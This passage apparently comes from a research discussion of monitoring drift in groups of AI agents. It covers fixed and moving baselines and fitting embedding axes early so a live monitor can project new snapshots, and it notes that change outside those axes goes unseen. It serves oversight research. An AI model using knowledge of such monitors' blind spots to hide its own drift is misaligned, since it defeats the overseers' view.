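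A researcher can preserve some of the value of a fixed baseline by using it only for questions whose correct answers stay constant, and using a moving baseline for questions about current events. Learning about a changing world should alter agents' answers about current events, but it gives a settled agent no reason to change its answers to the constant questions. The fixed baseline should start only after the agents have finished sharing what they knew at the beginning, because their answers to the constant questions also change during that period.

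A live monitor would also have to fit the axes to an early period and project new snapshots onto them. Helm and colleagues fitted both embeddings to all times together, so the system's position at step 400 depended partly on answers from later steps, which a live monitor would not have. If a growing share of each new snapshot lies outside the early axes, the agents are changing in directions that the plot cannot show.
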